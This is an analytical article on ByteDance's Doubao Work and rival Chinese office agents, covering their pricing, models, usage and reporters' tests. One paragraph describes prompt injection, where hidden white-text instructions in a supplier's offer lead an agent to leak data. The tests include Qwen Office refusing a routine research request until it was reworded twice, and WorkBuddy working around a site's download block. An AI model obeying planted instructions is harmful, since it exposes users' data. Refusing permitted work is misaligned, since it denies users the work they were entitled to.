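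DoNews argued that Coze taught companies how to use agents and then, because models improved, lost them just as they became valuable customers. A general assistant can now do simple jobs that once needed a workflow, while customers with complicated needs tend to switch to open-source tools or buy computing power directly.

But companies still pay for agent-building platforms. IDC put sales of platforms that run on a customer's own infrastructure at 1.75 billion yuan, seven times the cloud market. Volcano Engine leads this market too with HiAgent, whose 17.8% share comes to about 310 million yuan, more than six times the figure for Coze. ByteDance therefore had a better business selling large custom installations than a standard subscription at 980 yuan a month.

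Overlap with Doubao Work gave ByteDance another reason for the merger. A column on 钛媒体 argued that customers would not have known whether to buy Coze's enterprise edition or wait for Doubao Work. It predicted that Coze's office functions would move into Doubao Work and the rest would remain a platform for developers. The prediction is plausible, but ByteDance's notice mentions only product integration, without specifying which functions will go where.

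### Fewer users, but busy ones

Coze had 4.492 million monthly active users in August, about 440,000 (9.0%) fewer than in July, according to the research firm Xsignal in 新京报. The merger can't explain much of the drop, because the news came out on August 24. Competition from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which were all promoting office agents that month, is a likelier cause.

Coze's remaining users averaged 29.1 minutes and 20.1 uses over the month, more than users of the other leading office AI apps. This is still less than a minute a day, and the average can rise because occasional users leave. But minutes in the app could understate how much a company depends on Coze, since a workflow that runs by itself every morning may add no time.

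Coze still had millions of users, some of them quite attached to it, but too few were paying for the enterprise plans to support a separate business.

### The versions outside China

ByteDance does not appear to have announced a closure of Coze's international version. The October notice covers enterprise plans in China, including some bought through Volcano Engine, and does not mention the international version.

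It is unclear whether the October 23 closure also applied to Trae users abroad. In June 2026, Trae's English-language site offered Trae Work as a test version for computers, phones and the web, with separate modes for work and code. TechNode based its report of the closure on Trae's Chinese site. The update log that Releasebot copied is in English and describes the same migration, but an August entry refers to users' Feishu documents, not Lark, so the log may cover the Chinese edition.

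### Did ByteDance keep its promise?

ByteDance promised in August that existing users' "quanyi" would not be affected, 华尔街见闻 reported. The word can mean rights in general, but Chinese apps often use it for the benefits of a paid plan. The statement Caixin received was broader, covering users' services as well as their rights.

ByteDance has mostly kept its promise if it was only about paid benefits. Trae Work users kept their credits, and Coze's enterprise customers can use what they bought until their contracts or plans end. Customers on Coze's older plans will get refunds for unused time. But a refund doesn't compensate customers for the work of building a workflow, and those who wanted to keep the service have lost it.

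The promise about services is much harder to defend. Trae Work's users can do most of the same things in the new application, but ByteDance gave them only two weeks' notice that the old one would close. Coze's current enterprise customers have 14 months, which is long enough to plan a move if ByteDance names a replacement soon, but it had not named one when it announced the closure.

Customers on the older Coze plans had about nine weeks' notice. No export instructions were available by November 9, when customers had just over seven weeks left to move their workflows or rebuild them elsewhere.

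## Models, quotas and prices

Doubao Work launched in August on ByteDance's own Doubao 2.1 models. Since November 12, users have also been able to choose models from three other Chinese companies. The choice affects the price as well as the result, because one model can use dozens of times as much of a subscription's quota as another for the same job.

### Doubao 2.1 and its test results

Volcano Engine released the Doubao 2.1 family on June 23, a day before ByteDance began charging for Doubao's office mode. Subscribers got the strongest model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, while free users could try the mode with Doubao 2.1 Turbo up to a limit, 新京报 reported. By November, Doubao Work offered two in-house models, Pro and the lighter Doubao 2.1 Lite.

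The scores ByteDance announced for 2.1 Pro were for coding. According to 凤凰网, the model scored 59.8 on SciCode, a test of writing code for real research problems in five sciences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored lower. 2.1 Pro also beat GPT-5.5 on NL2Repo-Bench, in which a model builds a whole software project from a written description.

The evidence for agent work was two demonstrations. In one, the model worked continuously on a chip design for almost 18 hours, through nine rounds of revision. In the other, a developer had it direct more than 500 agents that built a 3D city with over 100 buildings. The model can evidently work for a long time, but ByteDance chose both examples, and neither closely resembles a task such as preparing a sales report.

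SaaS-Bench, the test of business tasks described earlier, is closer to office work. 2.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 High tied on it, and they also performed at roughly the same level on the coding tests. Claude Opus 4.7 led by about two tasks, which is too small a margin to show much about which model is better.

ByteDance also claimed that 2.1 Pro had become good enough for professional use. 董 reported that Tan Dai, the head of Volcano Engine, named Claude Opus 4.6 as the first coding and agent model to reach that point. ByteDance said 2.1 Pro did better than Opus 4.6 on several tests and cost almost 80% less. By then Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.6 with 4.7, and both American companies have since released stronger models.

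### Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek join the menu

On October 29, ByteDance gave team and enterprise subscribers access to three outside models: Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Individual users got them on November 12, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包工作接入Kimi、GLM和DeepSeek模型，不同模型按倍率消耗额度* (2026).

Companies don't need a separate contract with each third-party model developer. 李 (2026) reported in *豆包工作开放企业第三方模型调用能力，首批接入 Kimi、GLM、DeepSeek，调用按用量扣减 AI 点数* that the models are on by default and that ByteDance deducts their use from a company's existing AI points. Administrators can limit who uses which model and on what kind of device, or switch on all of one developer's models at once.

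Neither 李 nor 凤凰网科技 reported whose servers run the outside models, which would also matter to a company with confidential files. Other firms already host Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash themselves, so Volcano Engine could probably do the same and keep the data within ByteDance.

*豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (吕, 2026) reports that the same three developers were on the list on November 18. Later that month, ByteDance mainly changed how prominently it advertised the discounts.

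### How multipliers work

Doubao Work subscribers get an allowance of credits. Each model has a multiplier, shown beside its name in the menu, and the same kind of task uses fewer credits on a model with a lower multiplier.

Suppose a market report uses 500 credits on a model with a multiplier of 1. The 500 is invented, but the multipliers in the table are from November. The costs assume the standard plan, which gives 9,000 credits for 68 yuan, or about 0.0076 yuan per credit.

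| Model | Multiplier | Credits for one report | Cost | Reports from 9,000 credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 2.1 Lite or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.01 | 5 | 0.04 yuan | 1,800 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 0.65 | 325 | 2.46 yuan | 27 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.80 | 400 | 3.02 yuan | 22 |

Several outlets, including 钛媒体, reported the 0.01 multiplier. The other two multipliers come from an AI-generated article on 新浪财经, so they are less certain. The actual gap also depends on how many input and output tokens each model uses per task, so a model that needs several attempts loses some of its price advantage.

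Reviewers' bills give a better idea of real costs. The rocket animation comes from the DoNews column described earlier, and the other tasks come from 差评's *当大伙都在为token发愁时，豆包工作快把花费干成0元了？* (2026).

| Task | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a video game's release | Chosen automatically | Free |
| Adapt an open-source flight tracker for a phone (29 minutes) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Free |
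| Animate a rocket launch and landing (about 50 minutes) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.6 credits, or 0.15 yuan |
| Build a 3D seaside house in code | GLM 5.3 | 350 credits, or about 2.6 yuan |
| Build a rocket inside a game (about 10 minutes) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 2 yuan |

Some of these tasks were free because ByteDance doesn't charge for simple conversations or for small jobs on certain models. The flight tracker failed to load any flight data, which the reviewer blamed on the network.

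DoNews reported a larger test of 50 office tasks, including financial research, slides and app development, but didn't name the tester. The average cost per task was 0.065 yuan with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 3.134 yuan with GLM 5.3 and 3.990 yuan with Kimi K3.1 Pro. With DeepSeek, more than 88% of the tasks were free, so the other five or six must have averaged around 0.6 yuan each.

Cutting a model's multiplier to 0.01 makes most of its tasks free, because it brings them below the level at which ByteDance starts charging. ByteDance calls the cut a limited-time offer. When it ends, users' costs could rise by more than the multiplier does, because many tasks would no longer be free.

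The discount is also much larger than the difference in running costs. Doubleword's *Models & Pricing*, the price list of a company that hosts other developers' models, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.15 and $0.60, which is 13 to 17 times cheaper. In the 50-task test, DeepSeek was about 60 times cheaper than Kimi. If the two models used similar numbers of tokens, ByteDance was charging about a quarter as much for DeepSeek, relative to Kimi, as the cost difference would justify.

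ByteDance also charges fewer credits at certain hours on workdays and holidays, probably to move some work to times when its servers are less busy. That would suit scheduled overnight jobs.

### Subscriptions, trials and free credits

The subscription prices date from June 24, when ByteDance first charged ordinary Doubao users. 虎嗅 listed both the monthly and the annual prices.

| Plan | Monthly price | Annual price | Allowance | Monthly price for each standard allowance |
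|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68 yuan | 688 yuan | At least 5 times the free version's | 68 yuan |
| Enhanced | 200 yuan | 2,048 yuan | 4 times the standard plan's | 50 yuan |
| Premium | 500 yuan | 5,088 yuan | 10 times the standard plan's | 50 yuan |

The enhanced plan is better value than the standard plan for people who would use its full allowance. The premium plan gives no further discount, so it only makes sense for people who need more than four times the standard allowance. University students could get the standard plan for 38 yuan a month for up to six months.

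In June, the standard plan cost about half as much as ChatGPT Plus (roughly 135 yuan) but more than Kimi's cheapest plan (49 yuan). 虎嗅 reported that Chinese users were willing to pay an average of 48.3 yuan a month for AI. It also reported complaints that the enhanced plan was well behind Kimi's similarly priced plan, which could run ten complex tasks at once and included live financial data. Those complaints predate Doubao Work, which has since added teams of agents and financial connectors.

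The standard plan still cost 68 yuan in late November. If June's ratios still apply, the enhanced plan comes with 36,000 credits and the premium plan with 90,000.

Many individual users don't need to pay yet. The free 30-day subscription that ByteDance introduced with Doubao Work in August was still available to new users of the desktop version on November 12. Users also get 200 credits for signing in each day, and 400 on Mondays. Someone who signs in every day for 30 days collects 8,800 credits, almost as many as a month of the standard plan provides. The daily credits add up to only 6,800 or 7,000, so the total presumably includes a bonus for completing the month.

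These offers are for personal Doubao accounts. 差评 warned that they didn't apply to users who signed in with a Feishu account, so an employee who wants the agent to read company documents can't use the free credits for that.

Enterprise prices are harder to compare because companies pay for model use with AI points, and ByteDance's October announcement gave no price in yuan for a point. A company deciding whether to buy would do best to run a few typical jobs during the 14-day free trial of AI coworkers and record how many points each job uses.

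### Why an agent uses so many tokens

A chatbot usually answers a question with one call to the model, but an agent calls the model after every step, each time sending the instructions, the files it has opened and the results so far. According to 差评, a task whose first step uses a few thousand tokens can use hundreds of thousands overall.

The growth is faster than most people would expect. Take an invented job with 20 steps, in which the model starts with 5,000 tokens and every step adds another 5,000. It reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 10,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last:

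5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050,000 tokens

A single answer from the same starting point would need 5,000 tokens. Doubling the job from 20 steps to 40 brings the total to 4.1 million, almost four times as much, because later steps use more tokens.

Caching makes this affordable because a provider can store its work on text the model has already processed and charge much less when the same text is sent again. In the example, only 100,000 of the 1,050,000 tokens are new. At Doubleword's prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro, processing all of them would cost $2.10 without caching and $0.39 with perfect caching.

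That helps explain why the same task on the same model can cost different amounts in two office agents. DoNews listed caching, answer length and unnecessary reasoning as the main causes, and reported that Doubao Work cost 50–70% as much as similar products with GLM and Kimi. The comparison comes from an article promoting Doubao Work's discounts, and it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better engineering and how much from a lower price per credit.

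### Three estimates of Doubao's computing bill

Estimates of ByteDance's cost of running Doubao range from tens of millions to 720 million yuan a day. They all predate Doubao Work and mostly concern the free chatbot.

The lowest figure comes from LatePost, which reported that Doubao used tens of millions of yuan worth of computing power a day and earned less than 1 million yuan. 董 relayed the figure without a calculation, so LatePost probably got it from people who knew ByteDance's accounts. With more than 200 million daily users, the computing cost is less than half a yuan per user per day.

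Guolian Minsheng Securities, a Chinese brokerage, estimated in May that a day of free service costs 132 to 240 million yuan, based on the rate for the cheapest Doubao model, 龙 reported. At June's volume of 180 trillion tokens a day, that would be 0.73 to 1.33 yuan per million tokens. Although this is ByteDance's lowest rate, it is a price rather than the cost of running the model, so the real cost is lower if the rate includes a profit.

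The highest estimate circulated on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. It assumed a cost of 4 yuan per million tokens, 58% of it for hardware losing value and 29% for electricity, and 虎嗅 applied this to the full volume:

180 trillion tokens ÷ 1 million × 4 yuan = 720 million yuan a day

This figure is almost certainly too high. It comes to about 263 billion yuan a year, including 152 billion for hardware. The hardware amount roughly equals ByteDance's entire capital spending in 2025, although companies normally spread the cost of servers over several years.

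The calculation also treats all 180 trillion tokens as free use. Tian Feng, who founded the research institute of the AI company SenseTime, told 凤凰网 that business customers pay for every token they use and that free users are the real burden. The brokerage's estimate may also count paid tokens as free if it started from the total volume.

LatePost's figure is therefore probably the best estimate of the chatbot's cost early in the year, and the brokerage's range is a plausible upper limit for June. The chatbot was losing a great deal of money even at the lower figure.

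Subscriptions alone are unlikely to close the gap. Morgan Stanley estimated that they could bring in $101 million to $1.5 billion a year, depending on how many people use Doubao and whether 0.3% or 3% of them pay. The top of that range is about 28 million yuan a day, at most about a fifth of the brokerage's estimate. 龙 also cited a 36Kr report that the share of paying users wasn't one of ByteDance's main targets for 2026. According to that report, the plans were meant to show that the paid functions were worth having and make the heaviest users pay for some of what they use.

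### Rivals' models or ByteDance's own?

There are strong practical reasons to offer outside models. 爱范儿's *刚刚，豆包工作官宣接入 Kimi、DeepSeek，AI 模型自由来了* (2026) pointed out that users no longer have to switch tools when a task suits a different model. The DoNews columnist added that no model stays ahead for long. A company can also change models much more easily than it can change agents.

Offering outside models also gives ByteDance time to catch up, because customers who want a better model can find one without leaving Doubao Work. This makes it easier to follow Liang Rubo's advice to accept being behind for a while. Tencent and Alibaba also offer a choice of models, so a product with only Doubao models would have been at a disadvantage.

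ByteDance has technical and commercial reasons to rely on Doubao models. When users choose Kimi for a difficult job, ByteDance learns less about where its own model fails on that kind of work. It may also have to pay Moonshot, and it gives a competitor a chance to impress ByteDance's customers.

The November reviews suggest that this is a real risk, because they publicized rivals' models along with ByteDance's agent. When the reviewers at DoNews and 差评 chose a model themselves, they always chose an outside one, and the published results of the 50-task test were for the three outside models. The DoNews columnist chose DeepSeek partly for its discount and partly because so many other products use it, so these choices aren't evidence that Doubao 2.1 Pro is worse.

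ByteDance's prices give its own models some protection from competitors. Doubao 2.1 Lite has the same 0.01 multiplier as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so users can get the lowest price without switching from Doubao models. If the unconfirmed multipliers are right, 2.1 Pro is about 19% cheaper than GLM 5.3 for the same amount of work. That difference might persuade someone who considers the two equally good, but probably not someone who has to redo a report because of the cheaper model's mistakes.

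On balance, offering both is the better choice for Doubao Work, because a customer who uses Kimi inside it is worth more to ByteDance than one who leaves. But it exposes ByteDance to other companies' prices. By June, Zhipu had raised the price of access to its GLM models three times, by more than 60% in total. If ByteDance buys that access from Zhipu, another increase would force it to raise GLM's multiplier or pay the difference itself.

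## How Tencent's and Alibaba's products differ from Doubao Work

Doubao Work's main rivals are Tencent's WorkBuddy and Alibaba's Qwen Office. All three can write reports, make slides, work on spreadsheets and operate a computer. They differ mainly in which workplace platform they can read and what happens to a task when the user's computer is off.

### WorkBuddy

Tencent launched WorkBuddy on March 9, 2026, during the OpenClaw craze. Many people had found OpenClaw too hard to install. CnTechPost's *Tencent debuts WorkBuddy as easy-to-use version of OpenClaw* (2026) reported that WorkBuddy took as little as a minute to set up and could use all of OpenClaw's skills. Its core came from CodeBuddy, a coding tool Tencent had been developing for more than two years.

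Like Doubao Work, WorkBuddy plans and carries out a job from a one-sentence request, according to Tencent Cloud. *大厂AI入口大战升级，谁是最能干活的桌面Agent？* (心怡, 2026) describes how WorkBuddy handled problems in a July test. The reporter asked for a table of the ten latest items on OpenAI's news page. WorkBuddy could see only nine, and the site blocked its attempt to download the list another way. The agent then found the site's RSS feed, a machine-readable list of new articles, took ten items from it and tested the links. The job took about four minutes, although several earlier attempts had failed completely.

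According to Tencent Cloud, users can send WorkBuddy tasks from a phone through WeChat, WeCom (Tencent's workplace version of WeChat), QQ, DingTalk, Feishu and Slack. Sending a task through an app doesn't give the agent access to everything in it, though. WorkBuddy is more closely integrated with Tencent's own office products. Tencent Cloud's *Tencent WorkBuddy Enterprise* describes agents that read and write directly in WeCom, Tencent Docs and Tencent Meeting, and a separate skill lets WorkBuddy use QQ Mail. WeChat appears to be mainly for assigning tasks and sending finished files to colleagues.

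Tencent's WorkBuddy normally runs tasks on the user's own computer, which must stay on for the user to control it from a phone, according to Daily News' *Tencent WorkBuddy Launches Multi-Device Synchronization and Remote Task Control*. Tencent also offers companies a separate service that hosts agents in the cloud.

WorkBuddy offered a wide choice of models before Doubao Work did. In August its menu included Tencent's Hunyuan Hy3 and models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. In a July article by the outlet 定焦One, which 钛媒体 republished, Jiang Qingyun, an agent developer, said that Tencent's own models were not its strength, but that it had made a business out of this weakness. Users buy credits from Tencent whichever company's model they choose. Even so, within two weeks of Hy3's July 6 release, more than 60% of the users who picked a model themselves were picking Hy3, according to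 Analysys.

DoNews' *一次模型测评后，我开始重新理解WorkBuddy* (2026) describes a test that suggests the tools around a model matter a great deal. On an ordinary chat page, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash made many factual errors in a report on the phone industry and got stuck building a small game. The reviewers then gave the same model the same jobs in WorkBuddy, where it could search the web, open files and run code. It corrected many of the errors and finished the game. Some of the improvement may be luck, since models give different answers each time, but being able to test a game obviously helps in fixing it.

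Tencent's enterprise page also advertises protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions could make an agent leak data. The page says Tencent does this by keeping WorkBuddy's own system instructions in the cloud. That makes them harder to steal, but it wouldn't stop the agent from following instructions hidden in white text in a supplier's offer. The page also lists checking authorisation every time the agent calls an outside tool, which would probably help more.

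Tencent began consolidating its office agents before ByteDance did. On July 20, news came out that it was moving the business and some staff of its remote-control agent, QClaw, to Cloud Product Department 6, which already ran WorkBuddy. QClaw stayed on the market as a separate product. On September 2, Tencent opened WorkBuddy to outside developers, who can add skills, connectors and specialised agents, according to 雷峰网's *拆解 WorkBuddy、千问办公和豆包工作，它们其实不是同一种产品*.

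### Qwen Office and the products behind it

Alibaba's English name for Qwen Office is QwenWork, which is easy to confuse with QoderWork, one of the products it replaced. QoderWork was a desktop agent for Mac and Windows that Alibaba fully released on March 3, 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba fully opens desktop AI agent QoderWork to boost workplace productivity* (2026). On August 3, Alibaba combined it with MuleRun and Wukong into Qwen Office. Tests and rankings from before that date that mention QoderWork are therefore about the older product. Qoder, Alibaba's coding tool, is a separate product that still exists.

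Caixin's *Alibaba Releases New Qwen Model, Consolidates AI Office Tools* (2026) confirms the merger of QoderWork, MuleRun and Wukong, and Beijing Business Daily explained what each could do. QoderWork ran on the user's computer and was good with local files. MuleRun ran in the cloud, could work around the clock, and also made web pages, images and video. Alibaba Cloud says MuleRun uses a dedicated virtual machine that stays on after the user leaves. Wukong was Alibaba's attempt to connect an agent to workplace messaging.

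Before August, someone with contracts on a laptop, a long research job to run overnight and a team waiting in a group chat might have needed all three products. Each would have had its own login and memory, and the user would have had to move files between them.

Qwen Office is closely tied to DingTalk, and Alibaba put DingTalk's new chief executive, Chen Yusen, in charge of Qwen Office. At launch, it was available on the web and as a desktop program. Alibaba (2026) promised to build it into DingTalk soon, so that users could summarise group chats, create documents and schedule events there. By December it was in DingTalk's group chats and sidebar, according to 数智前线's *千问办公多端月活第一背后* (2026).

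Version 2.0, released on November 9, added a shared agent called Xiao Q ("Little Q"), which does a similar job to Doubao Work's AI coworkers. A team links its DingTalk chats, documents and tables to a shared project space, and Xiao Q uses them to follow the project and assign tasks. Users can also set a trigger, such as a message from a particular person, that starts a task.

钛媒体's *千问办公换上Qwen4，WorkBuddy慌不慌？* describes how its reporters paid for a seat and used Xiao Q to help organise a conference. They set it to watch a DingTalk group for messages about the merchandise. When the person responsible posted a change, Xiao Q acknowledged the message, identified the affected tasks and sent the reporters a list of risks and questions to settle. It also combined two colleagues' comments on a slide deck into four instructions and revised the slides. The reporters' main annoyance was having to leave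 DingTalk and open Qwen Office to start a task.

Alibaba gives users less direct control over the model than its two rivals do. At launch it offered four tiers, from Economy to Flagship, and individuals could select Qwen3.8, then its newest large model. On August 14 it added Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Later that month it introduced Standard and Advanced modes and the lighter Qwen3.8-Flash. TechNode's *Alibaba’s QwenWork adds Qwen3.8-Flash with a new Standard mode* (2026) reports Alibaba's estimate that Standard mode could handle about 95% of daily tasks, at about twice the speed and with 75% fewer tokens.

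In October, however, the DoNews reviewers who wanted to test Qwen3.8-Flash couldn't find a way to select it in the desktop program. According to Qwen Office, the available models depended on the account, the version and where the user opened the product. Hiding the models suits people unfamiliar with models such as GLM, but makes it harder to tell why a result was bad. A preview of the more powerful Qwen4-Max came out on November 11.

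### Baidu's office agents

Baidu, the search company, has two office agents that are easy to mix up because some articles mention only one. The first is Baidu Dazi (百度搭子, roughly "Baidu companion"), which added an enterprise version in July. According to 新京报, news came out on August 4 that Baidu was moving developers and resources into Dazi from dodo, an agent for its own staff. The other is Kuku AI (库库AI), from Baidu's document-sharing service, Wenku. It took that Chinese name on August 14, when Baidu also released a desktop version and added models from DeepSeek and Zhipu. On the day Doubao Work launched, 龙 listed Kuku AI as Baidu's competing product, while the usage figures in 新京报 are for Dazi.

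### The main differences in one table

| | Doubao Work | WorkBuddy | Qwen Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where users start | Its own program, the Doubao desktop app or Feishu (August) | Desktop or phone app (August); WeChat and WeCom (December) | Web or desktop program (August); DingTalk (December) |
| Company data | Feishu chats, documents, meeting notes and calendars (August) | Tencent Docs, Tencent Meeting and the ima knowledge base (October) | DingTalk chats, documents and tables (November) |
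| Where tasks run | User's computer or a cloud computer (August) | Mainly the user's computer (December) | User's computer or the cloud (November) |
| Models | Doubao, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek (November) | Hunyuan, GLM, MiniMax, Kimi and DeepSeek (August) | Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek (August); Qwen4-Max preview (November) |
| Team features | AI coworkers with their own Feishu accounts (December) | Outside developers' skills, connectors and agents (September) | Shared project space and Xiao Q (November) |
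| Personal plans, per month | 68 to 500 yuan (October) | 70 to 700 yuan (October) | 78 to 158 yuan (October) |
| Team plan, per seat per month | 198 yuan (October) | 198 yuan (October) | 198 yuan (October) |

The prices come from DoNews' *WorkBuddy、豆包、千问、Kimi横评*, published on October 15. A team of ten would pay 1,980 yuan a month for any of the three products. Doubao Work also had an annual price of 1,988 yuan per seat, which would save that team 3,880 yuan a year. Alibaba's higher plan costs 298 yuan per seat a month with a minimum of 50 seats, so companies pay at least 14,900 yuan a month.

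Plans with the same price don't necessarily cover the same amount of work. WorkBuddy and Qwen Office both charge in credits, but a credit from one has no fixed value in the other, and neither company publishes a price for a typical report. The allowances also expire on different schedules. WorkBuddy and Qwen Office give credits monthly, while Doubao Work's personal allowance is weekly, so someone who writes all their reports in the last week of the month could run out on Doubao Work even if they had barely used it before then.

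Outside China, WorkBuddy's *Pricing* lists an individual plan at $10 a month and a team plan at $40 per seat. Both include 1,000 basic credits, so a team pays the extra $30 per seat mostly for shared credits, central billing and an administrator's console.

### The same report on three platforms

Suppose a furniture importer needs slides for its Monday sales meeting. The week's figures are in a spreadsheet on the sales manager's laptop, and the branch managers have explained their results in the company chat. The sales manager starts the task on Friday evening and wants to close the laptop and go home. On Saturday, a supplier sends new prices by WeChat.

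| | Doubao Work, in a company on Feishu | WorkBuddy, in a company on WeCom | Qwen Office, in a company on DingTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | The manager uploads it so the cloud computer can use it | The agent reads it on the laptop | The manager uploads it so the agent can work in the cloud |
| Branch managers' comments | The agent reads the Feishu chats the manager can open | The agent uses its WeCom connection | The agent reads the DingTalk group linked to the project |
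| Laptop closed on Friday | Work continues | Work stops, unless the company pays for hosted agents | Work continues |
| New prices on Saturday | The manager copies them from WeChat into Doubao | The manager sends them to the agent in WeChat | The manager copies them from WeChat into Qwen Office |
| Finished slides | In Feishu, where colleagues can edit them | Ready to send by WeChat or WeCom | In the shared project space |

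WorkBuddy is the most convenient of the three for the supplier's message, but the least convenient when the laptop is closed. Leaving the laptop on all weekend would solve this, but isn't ideal if it contains customer data. Doubao Work and Qwen Office are hard to tell apart here, though Qwen Office might have a small advantage if the branch managers post late, because the manager could have their messages trigger an update to the slides.

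The differences are much larger if the company's agent doesn't match its chat platform. If the importer uses DingTalk but buys Doubao Work, the manager may have to paste in the branch managers' explanations, and colleagues would receive the slides as a file from outside their usual workspace.

Few people move easily between these platforms. 数智前线 cited QuestMobile data showing that the user overlap among DingTalk, WeCom and Feishu was only 0.84% of their combined users. If that counts only people who use all three, the share who use two could be much higher. But companies have good reason to keep their chats in one place, so most buyers will probably start with their existing platform's agent.

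### What happened when reporters tested them together

On September 13, 雷峰网 gave all three products the same sales ledger and request for a spreadsheet, slides and a summary. The ledger mixed date formats and units, and contained refunds, orders from other quarters, missing departments and suspicious amounts. The testers used one Mac, one network and each product's default settings. They did not establish which models were running, and each product loaded its own instructions, so the test compares whole products rather than their underlying models.

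All three delivered working spreadsheets with formulas and charts, but their totals for the quarter were very different.

| | Orders counted | Total | Suspicious 780,000 yuan | 22,100 yuan with no department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Office | 33 | 1,351,900 yuan | Left out | Included, labelled as having no department |
| WorkBuddy | 32 | 2,109,800 yuan | Included | Left out |
| Doubao Work | 34 | 2,131,900 yuan | Included | Included, marked for checking |

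The highest total is 57.7% above the lowest, and the suspicious order of 780,000 yuan accounts for the entire gap. North China leads in sales by a wide margin if the order is counted, but East China leads if it is excluded. Only someone at the company could know whether the order was real. An employee who sent any of these reports to the boss without reading the notes would be presenting the agent's guess as a fact.

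The three products checked their work differently, according to the logs. Qwen Office wrote tests for its own work, and one of them caught a serious error in which it had deleted normal orders and missed the suspicious one. In WorkBuddy, one agent processed the table and another recalculated it, correcting nine errors. Doubao Work made no errors this time, but its checks were weaker. It copied the 38 rows into a program by hand, twice, and then mainly compared the figures in its finished files with each other, which would not catch a number it had copied wrongly.

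DoNews used a larger file in October, with 4,510 monthly records of drinks shops from five brands. Each shop appeared once for every month it was open. Qwen Office added the months together when it analysed locations, so it counted three airport shops as 27. For another brand, which had 237 shops in total, it reported 700 in shopping centres.

Doubao Work and WorkBuddy avoided that mistake. Only WorkBuddy detected the two duplicates in September's 942 records, but it reported that about 60% of the largest brand's shops were in shopping centres, when the correct figure was 43.3%. Doubao Work missed the duplicates and put three shops in the wrong class of city. DoNews gave WorkBuddy credit for its checking, but Doubao Work's errors would do less harm in practice, because counting two extra shops out of 940 distorts the results far less than a 17-point error in a percentage. Doubao Work's interactive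 web page had the widest range of charts, though it was awkward to present in a meeting. The other two products each made 12 slides with too much text.

The November test by 钛媒体 compared WorkBuddy with Qwen Office before and after Qwen Office switched to Qwen4-Max. It did not include Doubao Work. WorkBuddy took 13 minutes to write a research report on how news about the private life of Nvidia's chief executive might affect the company. Qwen Office refused until the reporters had reworded the request twice, then finished in 11 minutes. It had taken almost two hours with the older model. WorkBuddy's report was still more detailed.

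The second task was to write a marketing plan, built around a television show, for a snack brand. The new Qwen model proposed hiring a celebrity who already represented a competitor, a conflict the older model had identified and avoided. WorkBuddy prepared separate plans for different budgets and for cases with and without the show's permission. The reporters concluded that Qwen Office had become much faster, but that WorkBuddy was still a little less trouble to use.

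心怡 ran the July test before Doubao Work and Qwen Office existed, so it used Doubao's earlier office mode and QoderWork, along with WorkBuddy and Baidu Dazi. The reporter tested all four on their free registration allowances. Each agent listed OpenAI's ten latest news items, and only four items appeared in all four lists. OpenAI's page put editors' picks first, while the RSS feed was sorted by date, and none of the agents prompted the user to choose an order. QoderWork was the slowest, at about 12 minutes, and the reporter had to complete more than five human-verification checks for it.

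These tests don't produce a clear winner. Each covers a handful of tasks, and the products changed between them. Doubao Work came first on the shop data and in SuperCLUE's October comparison, while WorkBuddy had the most thorough checking. Qwen Office has the weakest record on accuracy, though nobody appears to have repeated the shop test since Alibaba changed the model.

### Doubao's audience, Tencent's networks and Alibaba's customers

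One argument for ByteDance is that hundreds of millions of people already use Doubao. An opinion article on 虎嗅 in August argued that Doubao Work would not have to find its first users, whereas Tencent had not used WeChat to send people to WorkBuddy. It also cited Doubao's floating window and button, which stay on screen and offer help with whatever the user is doing. People who get used to asking Doubao first may never open WorkBuddy, even if it's installed.

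An individual can start using a free chatbot in a minute, while a company checks security, permissions and how the product fits its existing systems before buying. eWeek made this point at the launch, calling enterprise software "a different game". People who like Doubao at home often don't choose the software at work, so ByteDance's large audience is more useful for selling personal plans than for selling to a manufacturer with 5,000 employees.

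Li Yingtao, a partner at the consultancy Jiashi, told 定焦One that Tencent's main strength was its ability to reach people through WeChat and WeCom at low cost. This matters especially in small businesses, where orders, invoices and complaints often arrive by WeChat and staff need no training to give an agent instructions there.

Tencent has made only limited use of this advantage, if 虎嗅 is right that WeChat doesn't promote WorkBuddy. That may be sensible, since people could easily resent an office product appearing among their family chats. Li also thought Tencent understood complicated company processes less well than Alibaba. Jiang credited much of WorkBuddy's early growth to good timing with OpenClaw, a head start that a competitor with a better product could overcome.

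Alibaba claims that it already knows how companies buy software and organise their work. In August it said that DingTalk served more than 20 million businesses and organisations. 数智前线 gave the example of Intime, a department-store chain that sells vouchers for its shops in livestreams. Before a voucher goes on sale, staff have to check about 50 pieces of information, and five employees coordinate this in more than 60 DingTalk groups. An agent inside DingTalk can follow those conversations. In September Alibaba also announced work with SAP and Salesforce so that its agent can use the accounting, stock and customer records that many large companies keep in those systems.

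Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, considers Qwen Office and Doubao Work only partly comparable because, as he told Beijing Business Daily, Alibaba designed its product mainly for cooperation within companies, while ByteDance also wanted to serve the general public.

But having many business customers doesn't help Alibaba much if its agent gets their numbers wrong. If a chain asked how many airport shops it had and got an answer nine times too high, it would not trust the next report, however well the agent worked with DingTalk. Alibaba also had to combine three products and their teams within a few months. The article about Intime is favourable to Alibaba and gives no error rates, so it shows that large companies have suitable work for the agent, but not how well the agent does it.

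## Users and revenue: what the published figures measure

On November 18, ByteDance announced that Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users and over 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue (ARR) from companies. Tencent published figures for WorkBuddy the same day. Three research firms have also measured office agents since the summer, and their results can differ widely. Qwen Office had 1.22 million monthly users in August by one firm's count and 46.71 million in October by another's.

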